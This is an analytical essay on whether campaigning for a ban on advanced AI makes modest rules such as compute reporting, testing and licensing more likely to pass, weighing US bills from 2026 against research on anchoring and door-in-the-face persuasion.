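# Demanding an AI ban as a way to win smaller AI safety measures

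## The argument and what it assumes

Some campaigners who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) want governments to require developers to report what they are building, or to test it before the public can use it. Others want governments to halt work on the most advanced systems, or to outlaw superintelligence, a still theoretical kind of AI that would surpass human abilities across most fields. Some advocates think that loudly calling for a ban makes the smaller rules easier to pass, because a testing requirement looks mild by comparison. This reasoning draws on older ideas about haggling, persuasion and social movements. It also affects how safety groups use their credibility, since a group that has publicly demanded a ban may find it awkward to ask for a reporting rule soon afterwards.

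A *maximal demand* is a call to prohibit or halt the development of advanced AI, for example through a ban on superintelligence or a global pause. *Modest measures* are rules that let development continue under certain conditions.

### The ladder of demands

From weakest to strongest, the main demands ask the following of a developer:

1. Compute reporting: the developer tells the government about training runs or computing clusters above a stated size.
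2. Testing mandate: the developer evaluates a model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing weapons, before or after release.
3. Licensing: the developer gets official permission before it trains or releases certain models.
4. Conditional pause: the developer stops work on the most advanced systems until a stated condition holds, for example until a regulator is up and running.
5. Ban: the developer never builds the prohibited kind of system at all.

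Modest measures include reporting, testing, licensing and transparency duties such as publishing safety protocols. The pause and the ban are maximal demands.

"Compute" is the amount of calculation used to train a model, which legislators measure in arithmetic operations. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The leading ban bill would cover smaller training runs because its threshold is 10²⁵, a tenth as high, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

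Real bills usually combine weaker and stronger measures. The FRONTIER Act, as described in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would require independent audits and incident reports, which are modest demands. It would also allow a small pause, by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk".

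The ban bill covers even more of the ladder. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has clear rules in place, and prison terms of up to 20 years. During the pause, The Standard reports, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. After it, firms would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Without the ban and the pause, the bill would still create a licensing regime, which is the strongest of the modest measures. Compute reporting is far below licensing on the ladder, which matters for anyone who hopes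 the bill will make reporting look mild.

As of early December 2026, the binding modest rules in the United States come mainly from the states, which are acting without comprehensive federal legislation (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law this year over the objections of a tech trade group. Colorado's governor, by contrast, signed a notice-based replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). At the federal level, an executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release, and Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November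 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Meanwhile, demands for bans have multiplied. Both versions of the Sanders-Casar bill are in committee. The day after Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, tighter regulation and a superintelligence ban all at once (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems.

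### The argument, premise by premise

Holly Elmore, who organises PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* that the idea of a pause has gone from unthinkable to respectable in about three years. She has also argued that calling for a pause helps weaker rules, such as licensing and monitoring, because politicians find them easier to support once the public sees AI development as risky. Other defenders of PauseAI describe the group as an outrider, whose extreme position gives people with more moderate demands more room to make them.

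Anton Leicht raises the best-developed doubts in his spring 2026 essay *Press Play To Continue*. He thinks pause proposals will leave AI politics in worse shape, even for people who care only about catastrophic risk. Other sceptics prefer the reverse order, known as *foot-in-the-door*, in which advocates win something small and then ask for more.

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

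1. Lawmakers, and the people they listen to, hear the maximal demand.
2. They refuse it.
3. The refusal, or the comparison between the two proposals, makes them judge a modest measure more favourably.
4. That change of judgement reaches people who can vote for the measure.
5. The measure is worth having.

The argument requires that a modest safety measure be more likely to become law if advocates demand a ban than if they don't, and that the increase in likelihood be large enough to outweigh whatever allies and attention the demand loses them. A modest law that passes after a ban proposal does not establish this, since it might have passed anyway, or sooner, without the proposal.

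The premise that the demand will be heard looks the safest. In September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Tom's Hardware points out that much of the anger at data centres concerns electricity bills and noise. A lawmaker who hears that anger could conclude that the solution is cheaper power.

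Some versions of the argument depend on a refusal, because a person who says "no" to the ban may feel some need to make up for it. A bill that waits in committee is a poor substitute, since nobody has refused it in person. Other versions don't need a refusal. The ban can make smaller measures seem more moderate by comparison while it is still under consideration, and if it gains support, its supporters will have no reason to want it refused.

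The argument then depends on how the demand for a ban changes people's judgement of smaller measures. It assumes a *contrast effect*, in which something looks milder beside something more extreme. But the demand can also lead to *assimilation*, in which people group the milder thing with the extreme one and think it more extreme than they otherwise would. A senator who has just read about 20-year prison terms might find mandatory testing moderate, or might see it as the first step towards those terms. Only evidence can show which effect occurs.

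Most of the people who can vote on a federal bill do not support Sanders. Leicht stresses that moderates can stall federal legislation, and that few ideas from the radical ends of both parties have won 60 votes in the Senate. Lau and colleagues put the next Senate at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans, so a bill that needs 60 votes needs at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supports it. A president who has spoken against AI regulation would also have to sign the bill or be defeated. Demanding a ban might shift opinion among voters, journalists and safe-seat progressives without changing the positions of the four Republican senators the bill needs.

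The two camps disagree about whether modest measures are worth having. Leicht would start with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protections, then add independent assessment of developers, and leave narrower interventions until the assessors have found out what is wrong. A reply to him, *contra leicht on ai pauses*, objects that people propose a pause because they consider such steps inadequate. If they are right, a transparency law won through a ban campaign would be of little value, and it could do harm by persuading legislators that they have dealt with the problem.

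### Sincere and tactical demands

That objection raises a distinction between sincere and tactical demands, which recurs throughout the debate. A demand for a ban is *sincere* if the person making it thinks that nothing less is enough. It is *tactical* if she wants a smaller measure and is demanding the ban to help win it. Both kinds of campaigner may use the same words, but they would respond differently to an offer of mandatory testing. The tactical campaigner would accept it and stop, while the sincere one might accept it but would have to keep campaigning.

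Many real advocates fall between these types. Elmore wants the pause itself and regards its effect on weaker rules as a bonus. This position is coherent and probably common, but it means the tactic often depends on people who do not share its aim. A moderate group may benefit from a ban campaign that it did not start and cannot direct or end.

Outsiders cannot know a sponsor's motives, but they can read the text of a bill. Sanders defends the superintelligence ban in plainly sincere terms, telling reporters that if company leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them go further. His earlier bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, from March 2026, would halt construction of new AI data centres "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation", according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium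 on AI data centers*. The sponsors presented the halt as a way to buy time for federal guardrails, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. They may mean every word of the demand, but unlike a permanent ban, the bill states what would end the halt, so opponents can see what the sponsors would accept in exchange.

### Four mechanisms under one name

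Advocates often say that demanding a ban "shifts the Overton window", without explaining how. The phrase covers at least four processes, which differ in who has to speak, who has to listen and what has to change.

| Mechanism | Who speaks | Who listens | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | A party to a negotiation | The other party, or someone who must settle on a figure | The listener's estimate or counter-offer moves towards the opening figure |
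| Door-in-the-face | One requester, who asks twice | The same person both times | The listener treats the smaller request as a concession and feels some pull to answer it |
| Radical flank | Two groups, one more extreme than the other | A third party, such as a lawmaker | The listener thinks better of the moderate group because of the extreme one |
| Overton window | Anybody, usually many people over years | The public and the politicians who watch it | A politician can support a policy that used to look unreasonable |

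An *anchor* is a first figure or proposal that pulls later judgements or offers towards itself. Anchoring works most naturally when the parties are arguing over a quantity, such as the compute threshold. If negotiators who began at 10²⁶ operations settled lower because the ban bill had proposed 10²⁵, that would be anchoring. The ban itself is harder to treat as an anchor because it doesn't specify a number of operations.

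*Door-in-the-face* means making a large request that the listener refuses, then a smaller one that is the real aim. Psychologists have tested it in many experiments. The same requester has to make both requests, which matters for AI. If Sanders asked a Republican senator to back the ban, was refused, and then asked for a vote on mandatory testing, the senator might feel that Sanders had given something up. If the testing bill came instead from a think tank that had never wanted a ban, nobody would have conceded anything.

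A *radical flank* is a group within a movement whose aims or tactics are more extreme than those of its other groups, and here different people have to make the two requests. The day the superintelligence bill came out, Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said that its sponsors "deserve credit" but that his organisation wanted "a more measured approach", as Roll Call reported. For the flank to help him, lawmakers must notice the gap between him and Sanders and view him more favourably because of it. Experiments on radical flanks test that reaction directly. Leicht doubts that the condition holds in AI politics. He writes that when the data centre bill appeared, Democratic moderates such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole premise and did not offer a milder version.

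The *Overton window* is the range of policies that politicians can support without looking unreasonable. Elmore uses the term more broadly, for the range of thoughts that a society finds acceptable at a given time. Her examples of it moving include former senator Mitt Romney calling the risk of extinction from AI the country's most urgent priority. These examples support the claim that the window moved, but they are weaker evidence that demands for a pause moved it, because AI systems became far more capable over the same three years, which would have worried people with or without a campaign. The concept doesn't explain what moves the window, and accidents and elections can move it too. A demand can also narrow the window, which is easy to forget when picturing it as sliding. Leicht expects moderates to condemn the data centre moratorium because doing so is an easy way to prove that they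 are not against technology. A politician who has publicly condemned it has less freedom to support anything that resembles it.

The four mechanisms also require different behaviour. Anchoring works best for whoever names a figure early. Door-in-the-face requires the same organisation to demand a ban, then drop it and ask for less. A radical flank helps only while it stays visibly separate from the moderates and keeps asking for more. Moving the Overton window takes years of repeating the demand, which an organisation stops doing if it gives up the ban in exchange for a testing mandate.

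## How an opening number pulls a settlement

People who advise asking for more than you want are usually thinking of anchoring. Lawyers call this way of bargaining the "maximalist strategy", according to a passage by Gerald Williams and Charles Craver reprinted in *Making Offers and Other Concessions*. The advice rests on decades of experiments, most of them about prices.

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a townhouse listed at $750,000. Psychologists have two main accounts of how that price affects a buyer who has no firm idea of the house's value. In *insufficient adjustment*, she moves down from $750,000 and stops at the first figure that seems plausible, which leaves her closer to the asking price than she would otherwise have been. In *selective accessibility*, the price brings to mind facts that would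 justify it, such as the oak floors and the large garden, so a high figure seems fair. In both accounts, she makes a higher counteroffer, and because the haggling starts from there, the final price tends to be higher too.

An opening offer can also give the other side information. Oesch and Galinsky, in *First offers in negotiations*, point out that a buyer rarely knows the lowest price a seller would take, so she uses the asking price to estimate it. A high asking price can also suggest that the seller has other buyers.

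In *Winning a battle but losing the war*, Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach (2014) had Israeli business students bargain in pairs over a pharmaceutical plant. The seller could get 17 million shekels by breaking the plant up, and the buyer could build a new one for 25 million, so any price in between suited both. The researchers told about a third of the buyers to open with an extreme offer. The first offer averaged 17.9 million in those pairs and 25.3 million in pairs whose buyers were told only to do their best. The plant sold for an average of 19.9 million in the first group and 21.5 million in the second.

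So buyers who opened 7.4 million lower on average settled on a price 1.6 million lower, about a fifth of the difference in openings. The fraction is nearly a third when measured against another group of pairs, whose buyers had no tactical instructions. In both comparisons, most of the extra demand was lost in the bargaining. The evidence is limited, because each group had only a few dozen pairs and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass than two-tailed tests. With two-tailed tests, one of the two price differences would have narrowly missed the usual standard of significance.

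### How large the effect is

Researchers need a common unit to combine experiments in shekels, dollars and euros. One such unit is *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely results scatter within a group. In the shekel experiment, the standard deviation of the price was about 2.7 million, so a gap of 1.6 million gives a g of about 0.6. Researchers conventionally call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

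The correlation *r* measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other.

Petrowsky and colleagues collected 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Of these effects, 320 concern how much value the person making the offer got from the deal, and come from three comparisons. The last column gives the estimates after one statistical correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than null ones.

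| Comparison | Number of effects | Average g | Corrected g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening first against opening second | 80 | 0.42 | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.50) |
| Size of the first offer and value of the deal | 53 | 1.56 (r = 0.62) | 0.82 (0.00 to 1.49) |
| Ambitious against moderate first offer | 187 | 1.14 | 0.56 (−0.02 to 1.19) |

The correlation of 0.62 means that the size of the first offer statistically accounts for about 38% of the variation in deal value. This isn't proof that the offer caused the better deal, because a seller with a good house will both ask for more and get more. The argument about bans depends on the comparison of ambitious with moderate offers. The experimenters chose those opening figures themselves, so the difference in results comes from the offer.

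An effect size of g = 1.14 is very large for psychology. *The start of the deal* (Schweinsberg, 2026), an article for managers by a researcher who worked on the meta-analysis, translates it as ambitious offers doing better about 75% of the time. That percentage is converted from g rather than counted from the results of individual negotiations.

The measured effect grows by about 0.045 for every percentage point of difference between the two openings being compared. One set of scenarios in the pool compared asking prices near $350,000 with ones near $150,000 and produced values of g between 9 and 17. Removing outliers did not change which results were statistically significant, but the average still depends on how far apart the experimenters set the openings. Many of the "deals" were only counteroffers, because in a scenario study the participant writes one down and the negotiation ends there.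 Petrowsky and colleagues counted these together with real settlements after finding no significant difference in effect size between the two.

Publication bias is the bigger worry. The team tested for it with seven methods, four of which showed signs of it for ambitious offers. The Bayesian correction in the table halves the effect to 0.56, with an interval that just includes zero. Another correction reduces it to 0.32, but that method can be unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. Three of the corrections reduce the advantage of merely making the first offer to about zero. Only 6 of the 90 studies had registered their predictions in advance, the usual safeguard against picking out favourable results afterwards.

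Petrowsky and colleagues conclude that the effects are real and at least small to moderate, partly because their own preregistered experiments replicated them. That seems right for simple price bargaining, but a campaigner who quotes 1.14 is using the highest estimate available. That estimate also covers only negotiations that ended in a deal, and ambitious offers make a deal less likely.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial settings. Of the 374 effects, 366 come from laboratory experiments, written scenarios or classroom exercises, and 357 come from people who dealt with each other only once. The best evidence from outside these settings is a study of more than 26 million negotiations on eBay. Schweinsberg, one of its four researchers, reports that lower opening bids lowered the final price. The best opening bid averaged around 80% of the list price, but it ranged from 33%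 to 95% depending on the product, the demand for it and how much the buyer cared about closing the deal. EBay buyers and sellers have their own money at stake, but they are bargaining over one number, usually with a stranger.

### The factory sale

For their own test, Petrowsky and colleagues reused the sale of a pharmaceutical plant, this time with 1,052 Americans recruited online. Every participant played the buyer and had instructions to pay no more than $25 million. A scripted seller opened at $21 million, $26 million, $31 million or $36 million, and each buyer saw only one of these prices. The buyer first guessed how likely the talks were to fail and rated the relationship with the seller, then made a counteroffer. The seller refused any counteroffer below the asking price and asked for more, until the buyer matched the asking price or had made four counteroffers.

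Higher asking prices led to higher counteroffers. The seller's opening accounted for about 13% of the variation in buyers' first counteroffers and about 32% in their last ones. Three of the four openings were above the buyer's limit, so the experiment also tested demands the buyer could not accept. A senator who would never vote for a ban is in roughly the same position as a buyer asked to pay $36 million.

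The experiment's design accounts for some of this pattern, however. Buyers who could have the plant for $21 million had no reason to bid more, so their counteroffers stopped there regardless of how the opening number affected their thinking. Buyers facing a $31 million price had room to bid higher, and a seller who never came down gave them a reason to keep raising their offers. That may be why the effect was larger in the last round than in the first. The last counteroffer is also a stand-in for a sale price, since the seller conceded nothing and many of these negotiations would have ended without a sale.

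The experiment gave less support to theories of why anchoring works. After the bargaining, participants answered questions about what they had been thinking. If selective accessibility were at work, buyers who faced a high price should have thought more about the plant's good points, but they reported thinking about them less. Under the theory of insufficient adjustment, they should have felt reluctant to move away from the seller's figure, but they reported having moved far enough from it. Petrowsky and colleagues offer two explanations as speculation, and both are plausible. People may not notice that they have adjusted too little because they have moved a long way in dollars, and an outrageous price may make buyers too angry to admire the plant.

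Of the processes expected to help the person making the offer, only perceived power did so. Buyers thought a seller who asked for more was in a stronger position, and they bid more. In a separate analysis of the factory sale, perceived power accounted for 44% of what the measured processes could explain about final counteroffers. A seller looks powerful because he can refuse to sell, and a senator whose vote a bill needs can likewise withhold it. A campaign group outside Congress has no vote to withhold, so if the effect depends on apparent power, its bold demands should move the settlement less.

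### Experts, extreme openings and arguments

Experience doesn't seem to give much protection against anchoring, so lawmakers and their staff may be susceptible even though they negotiate for a living. Oesch and Galinsky describe simulated price negotiations between experienced managers in which the first offer explained more than half of the variation in the outcome. Maaravi and colleagues note that anchors have also shifted judges' verdicts and property valuations.

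Having another reference point in mind protects people from anchoring. In experiments by Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler, the effect of the first offer disappeared when the recipient thought about her own target or about the worst deal the other side would accept. A company lobbyist already has a target before a meeting, and so does a senator who has promised his voters not to hold back American technology. A staff member who has to pick a figure for a technical rule, and has never thought about it before, is more likely to be anchored.

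Oesch and Galinsky report that the best openings lie just outside the range of possible deals. If an opening is far beyond that range, the other side may ignore it, take it as an insult or decide that no agreement is possible. In a series of experiments by Yossi Maaravi and Sandra Segal, which Petrowsky and colleagues include in their data, job candidates opened with salary requests from $9,000 to $21,000. In the first experiment, raising the request from $11,000 to $15,000 increased counteroffers a great deal (g = 1.94), but raising it from $15,000 to $19,000 had almost no further effect (g = 0.05). In the later experiments, requests above $15,000 did increase counteroffers further, though usually by less. Excessive requests mostly gained little over moderate ones, but they did not lead to lower counteroffers. These results may not apply to a demand for an AI ban, because the highest salary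 request was little more than twice the lowest, and it is hard to say what multiple of a testing mandate a permanent ban would be.

Giving reasons can also weaken an anchor. Maaravi and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which adding an argument to a first offer reduced its pull when the other side had counterarguments available. In one of those experiments, the advantage of opening first had a g of 1.28 without an argument and 0.26 with one, according to the Petrowsky data. Each group had only about twenty people, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The finding still counts against using a ban demand as an anchor, because a campaign for an AI ban consists almost entirely of arguments, and the companies that oppose it have plenty of replies.

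### Numbers inside an AI law

A first offer has less influence when people negotiate more than one issue, such as the provisions of a bill, than when they negotiate only one, such as the price of a car. Across all the value results that Petrowsky and colleagues collected, the average effect size (g) was 1.17 in negotiations over one issue, 0.35 over two and 0.71 over three or more. With several issues, one side can give way on the deadline in exchange for getting its way on the fine. The team found the same difference between its own two experiments. A one-step rise in the seller's opening offer moved final counteroffers by 0.50 standard deviations in the sale of a factory and by 0.38 in the sale of a café with several terms to settle.

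These comparisons have weaknesses. The café and factory negotiations differ in more than the number of terms. Only three of the studies that compared ambitious with moderate offers involved more than one issue, which is too few to establish a difference. The safest conclusion is that an ambitious opening still helps on average in complicated negotiations, but less than in simple ones.

Anchoring also seems to work term by term. Oesch and Galinsky describe a study by Simone Moran and Ilana Ritov in which each opening offer combined several terms, including furnishing, payment and floor. The reply on each of these three terms depended on the opening level of that same term. So an anchor does not have to be a price, but in that study it was still a level of the term it affected.

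Fines, compute thresholds and reporting deadlines are all amounts that can be negotiated up or down. Suppose a Senate committee has agreed that developers must report serious incidents and is now choosing the deadline. Developers want 30 days. A safety group wants the deadline to be as short as possible and can open by asking for ten days or for one. Suppose also that asking for ten would lead to a settlement of 16 days.

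If the group opens with one day, the staff member drafting the rule has to consider why anyone would ask for that. She thinks of a stolen model that spreads within hours, and of a regulator who can't warn other firms about an attack nobody has reported. She still rejects one day as unworkable, but she proposes eight days instead of twelve, and the developers have to argue her up from there. Suppose the settlement moves by the same fraction as in the Israeli plant sale, a fifth to a third of the difference between the openings. The openings differ by nine days, so the deadline falls by two or three days, to 13 or 14. That gain might be worth having, but the fraction comes from students trading an imaginary factory, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

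Oesch and Galinsky note that anchors are strongest when information is scarce. This should make compute thresholds easier to anchor, since nobody has an established method for deciding how much compute makes a model dangerous. But legislators can look up the figures in earlier AI laws, and those compete with any new one. The proposed thresholds are also powers of ten, which should weaken them slightly as anchors, because Maaravi and colleagues cite evidence that round numbers make worse anchors than exact ones.

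Petrowsky and colleagues included only first offers from a party to the negotiation, not figures from third parties. Their averages therefore apply to a senator who opens with a strict deadline in talks with another senator, but not to a figure that both senators have read in a campaign group's press release. Such a figure may still have an effect, since even arbitrary numbers influence people's estimates, but estimating the size of that effect requires other research.

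Anchors can also affect the person making the demand. In *Anchors weigh more than power* (2015), negotiators with a poor fallback offer did worse than negotiators with none, although they felt more powerful. The poor fallback served as a low anchor for their own opening, so they asked for less. A safety group that already has a voluntary reporting scheme could make the same mistake and demand a law that goes too little beyond the scheme. This is a reason to decide on an ambitious opening, though not necessarily a ban, before looking at what is on offer.

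### Whether a ban and a test lie on one scale

The deadline example works because everybody has accepted that there will be a deadline and is arguing about its length. If the safety group opens by demanding that nobody build advanced AI, the staff member still has to choose between 12 days and 16, and the demand contains no number of days for her to move away from. A mandatory test raises the same difficulty, because it is a condition on building a model, and under a ban there would be no model to test.

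Lawmakers can rank these measures from compute reporting up to a ban, but a ranking doesn't show how far a ban is from a testing mandate, or what it would mean to go a third of the way from one to the other. A buyer who hears $36 million and thinks it too high can answer with $24 million or $24.5 million, while a senator who thinks a ban too strong has no such continuous range of options between a ban and a testing mandate.

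A better version of the reply converts everything into a common unit, such as delay. Testing might hold up a release for three months and a pause for two years. If a lawmaker thinks of AI rules as amounts of delay, a two-year pause could make six months of testing seem short. This is the most promising way to rescue the anchoring argument, and it favours a pause with a stated length over a permanent ban, which gives lawmakers no number of months to adjust from. But lawmakers may instead see stopping the technology and checking it as separate kinds of proposal, in which case the length of the pause wouldn't affect the length of the test.

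Selective accessibility might also connect opening numbers to ban demands, because it works through the facts that come to mind. A demand for a ban might make a senator think about AI systems that escape their developers' control, and that risk is a reason to want testing. But the senator could instead conclude that testing is pointless, because if superintelligence would be uncontrollable, a test of the finished system comes too late. The self-reports from the factory sale are another reason for caution, since the higher prices there did not bring more supporting facts to buyers' minds.

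Researchers could settle much of this by showing one group of legislative staff a proposed ban, showing another group nothing, and asking both how strict a testing mandate should be. The studies behind the large averages involved tasks like buying cars, selling houses and negotiating salaries, so a campaigner who cites them to predict how proposing a ban would affect a testing mandate is extending them to a different kind of choice.

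The settlements that lie between a ban and no ban are smaller bans. Examples include a pause with an end date, a prohibition on one technique such as recursive self-improvement, and a ban with exemptions for medical research. If the demand for a ban acts as an anchor, it should make these settlements more likely. An advocate whose real aim is testing would do better to ask for more testing than they expect to get, for instance a year of outside evaluation before release in the hope of getting four months.

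## Asking for too much, being refused, and asking for less

A ban makes a poor anchor because it contains no number to bargain down from, but the door-in-the-face technique doesn't need one. If the technique carries over to politics, a senator who has just refused a safety group's request for a ban should be more willing to support a testing mandate than if the group had asked only for the mandate.

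### The trip to the zoo

The name comes from a 1975 paper by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and five colleagues. In their first experiment, an assistant stopped students who were walking alone across a campus. The assistant asked some of them to spend two hours a week, for at least two years, as a kind of older brother or sister to a young person from a juvenile detention centre. They all refused. The assistant then asked them to take a group from the centre to the zoo for two hours, and 50% agreed. Of the students who were asked only about the zoo, 17% agreed.

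Other students heard about both jobs before they answered and could choose either. Nobody chose the two-year job, and 25% chose the zoo job. Each group had 24 students. Four volunteered for the zoo when the assistant mentioned only that job, six when he described both, and twelve when they had already refused the larger one. Just hearing about the larger job made little difference. When Representative Ansari called for a pause, tighter regulation and a superintelligence ban all at once, her listeners were in much the same position as the students who heard about both jobs together.

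The second experiment tested whether the same person has to make both requests. Two assistants approached each student. In one version, the first assistant made the large request and walked away after the refusal, and the second then asked about the zoo. Only about 10% of these students agreed, compared with about 55% when one assistant made both requests and 32% when students heard only about the zoo. Each group had about 20 students, so the drop from 32% to 10% could be chance, but the difference between 55% and 10% is too large to dismiss as chance.

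In the third experiment, Cialdini's team tested whether asking twice would help on its own. Some students heard an equally small request before the one about the zoo, and it made no difference to how many agreed to the zoo request.

FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one repeat of the 1975 study, in Genschow, Westfal and colleagues' *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021). In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the team suggests that researchers had avoided the older classics because repeating them takes trained assistants and a lot of time. To repeat the third experiment, the team approached 410 people at the University of Cologne, 317 of them women. It had calculated that 395 people would give a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.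 A reader copied the resulting rates from the paper onto the annotation site Hypothesis (2021).

| What the students heard | Agreed to the zoo trip, 1975 | Agreed, Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| Large request, then the zoo | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| Another small request, then the zoo | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Only the zoo | 33.3% | 37.9% |

In Cologne, making the larger request first raised agreement to the smaller one by about 13 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. If anything, the method understates the effect, because the team left out students who accepted the two-year job, who would probably have agreed to the zoo trip too. On the other hand, students who stop to talk to a stranger may be more helpful than most. The Cologne team did not repeat the second experiment, so the result about a change of requester still has no direct replication.

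### Why a refusal might help the next request

Cialdini's team explained the effect as a *reciprocal concession*. The assistant has come down from two years to two hours, and the student feels she should concede something too. If they were right, the effect should disappear when somebody else makes the smaller request, as it did in 1975, and a larger retreat should work better. A later analysis of published experiments found correlations of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.68 between the size of the retreat and the size of the effect in three separate sets of comparisons. The sets were small, at 25, 12 and 9 comparisons, and the experiments differed in other ways too.

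If this explanation is right, starting with a ban should help a campaigner most in winning the weakest measures, because dropping from a permanent ban to compute reporting is a bigger retreat than dropping to licensing. That is of little use to a campaigner who considers compute reporting nearly worthless.

The 1975 experiments are evidence against another possible cause of door-in-the-face, simple contrast, in which two hours at the zoo sounds like very little after two years. If contrast were enough, it shouldn't have mattered who described the larger job or whether the student had refused it, but both mattered a great deal. Many people who defend ban demands seem to have contrast in mind. Contrast between separate political groups still needs its own test.

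People may agree to the smaller request to relieve their guilt about refusing the larger one. If so, the technique should work only if they feel bad about refusing and think that the smaller favour will make up for it. Murray Millar tested both conditions in an experiment where people leaving a health study were asked to record their meals for three months and, when they refused, for four days. Some were told that their refusal would harm the research, and some that four days would be just as useful as three months. Only people who were told both agreed more often than people asked for four days from the start. They also kept the diary more often. In a separate experiment, the technique worked less well when the requester treated the refusal as acceptable, and better when the requester treated it as unacceptable.

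According to the *social responsibility* explanation, people agree to the smaller request because they believe they ought to help others and refusing twice would violate their own standard, not because they are bargaining. When researchers asked people to compare door-in-the-face conversations with other situations, the conversations seemed more like helping than negotiating. If this explanation is right, the technique should work for good causes and fail in ordinary commerce. But a seller at a hut in the Austrian Alps sold more cheese when he first offered passers-by two pounds for eight euros and then one pound for four than when he offered only the one pound. He did best when he wore traditional clothes, spoke in the local dialect and remarked that two pounds was probably too much anyway. Buying cheese isn't charity, so the technique can work without a good cause.

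Genschow and colleagues think their results support reciprocal concessions. Most of the students who first heard another small request had presumably refused it, but this did not make them more willing to go to the zoo. On the researchers' view, this was because the assistant had not retreated from a larger request. A defender of the guilt explanation could reply that refusing two years of company to a child in detention feels worse than refusing one outing. Researchers tried to measure the feelings directly in an experiment with door-to-door fundraisers, but people's guilt, obligation and sense of negotiating rose and fell together too closely to separate. Several of these processes may operate at once.

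If the technique works mainly by making people feel guilty about refusing the first request, it may have little effect on firm opponents of an AI ban. A senator who opposes a ban on principle, and tells his voters so, has little reason to feel guilty about rejecting one.

### Saying yes and doing it

The zoo experiments measured whether people agreed to a request, not whether they turned up. University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012) describes a meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and colleagues that measured agreement and behavior separately. The correlation between using the technique and getting a "yes" was r = 0.126 over 78 comparisons. The correlation between using it and people doing what they had been asked was 0.052 over the 39 comparisons that recorded this, which is too close to zero to count as an effect.

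More experiments have since raised both figures slightly. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) reports r = 0.14 for agreeing to the smaller request, from 89 comparisons, and r = 0.08 for carrying it out, from 53. Both results are statistically significant, and the effect on what people do has grown over the years. The technique therefore seems to produce more than empty promises, though its effect on action is still small.

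Odds make these correlations easier to interpret. The odds of agreement are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The standard conversion has two steps. The first turns r into *d*, which is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples, and the second turns d into an *odds ratio*, the number by which the technique multiplies the odds:

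d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

odds ratio = e^(πd/√3)

For r = 0.14, d is about 0.28 and the odds ratio is about 1.67. Multiplying odds of 0.43 by 1.67 gives odds of 0.72, which is a 42% chance. The percentages in the table come from calculations like this one, and the meta-analyses did not report them.

| Result | r | Odds ratio | A 30% chance becomes | A 5% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing, Feeley and colleagues | 0.126 | 1.59 | 40% | 7.7% |
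| Doing, Feeley and colleagues | 0.052 | 1.21 | 34% | 6.0% |
| Agreeing, 50-year review | 0.14 | 1.67 | 42% | 8.1% |
| Doing, 50-year review | 0.08 | 1.34 | 36% | 6.6% |

If r is instead treated as the correlation in a table of two groups and two answers, the 50-year review's 42% and 36% become a point or two higher. By that method, the Cologne result corresponds to an r of about 0.13, close to the average for the whole literature. The first experiment, in 1975, corresponds to about 0.35, so a campaigner who expects agreement to triple as it did then is relying on an unusually good result.

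The last column of the table better fits a senator who is very unlikely to support a testing mandate. If each of the 44 Republicans in the next Senate had a 5% chance of supporting one, about two would vote for it on average. If the technique worked on senators as it does on students, and all 44 had personally refused a ban first, the average would rise to between three and four based on the figure for agreeing to a request, or just under three based on the figure for carrying it out. A bill that needed four Republican votes would still usually fall short.

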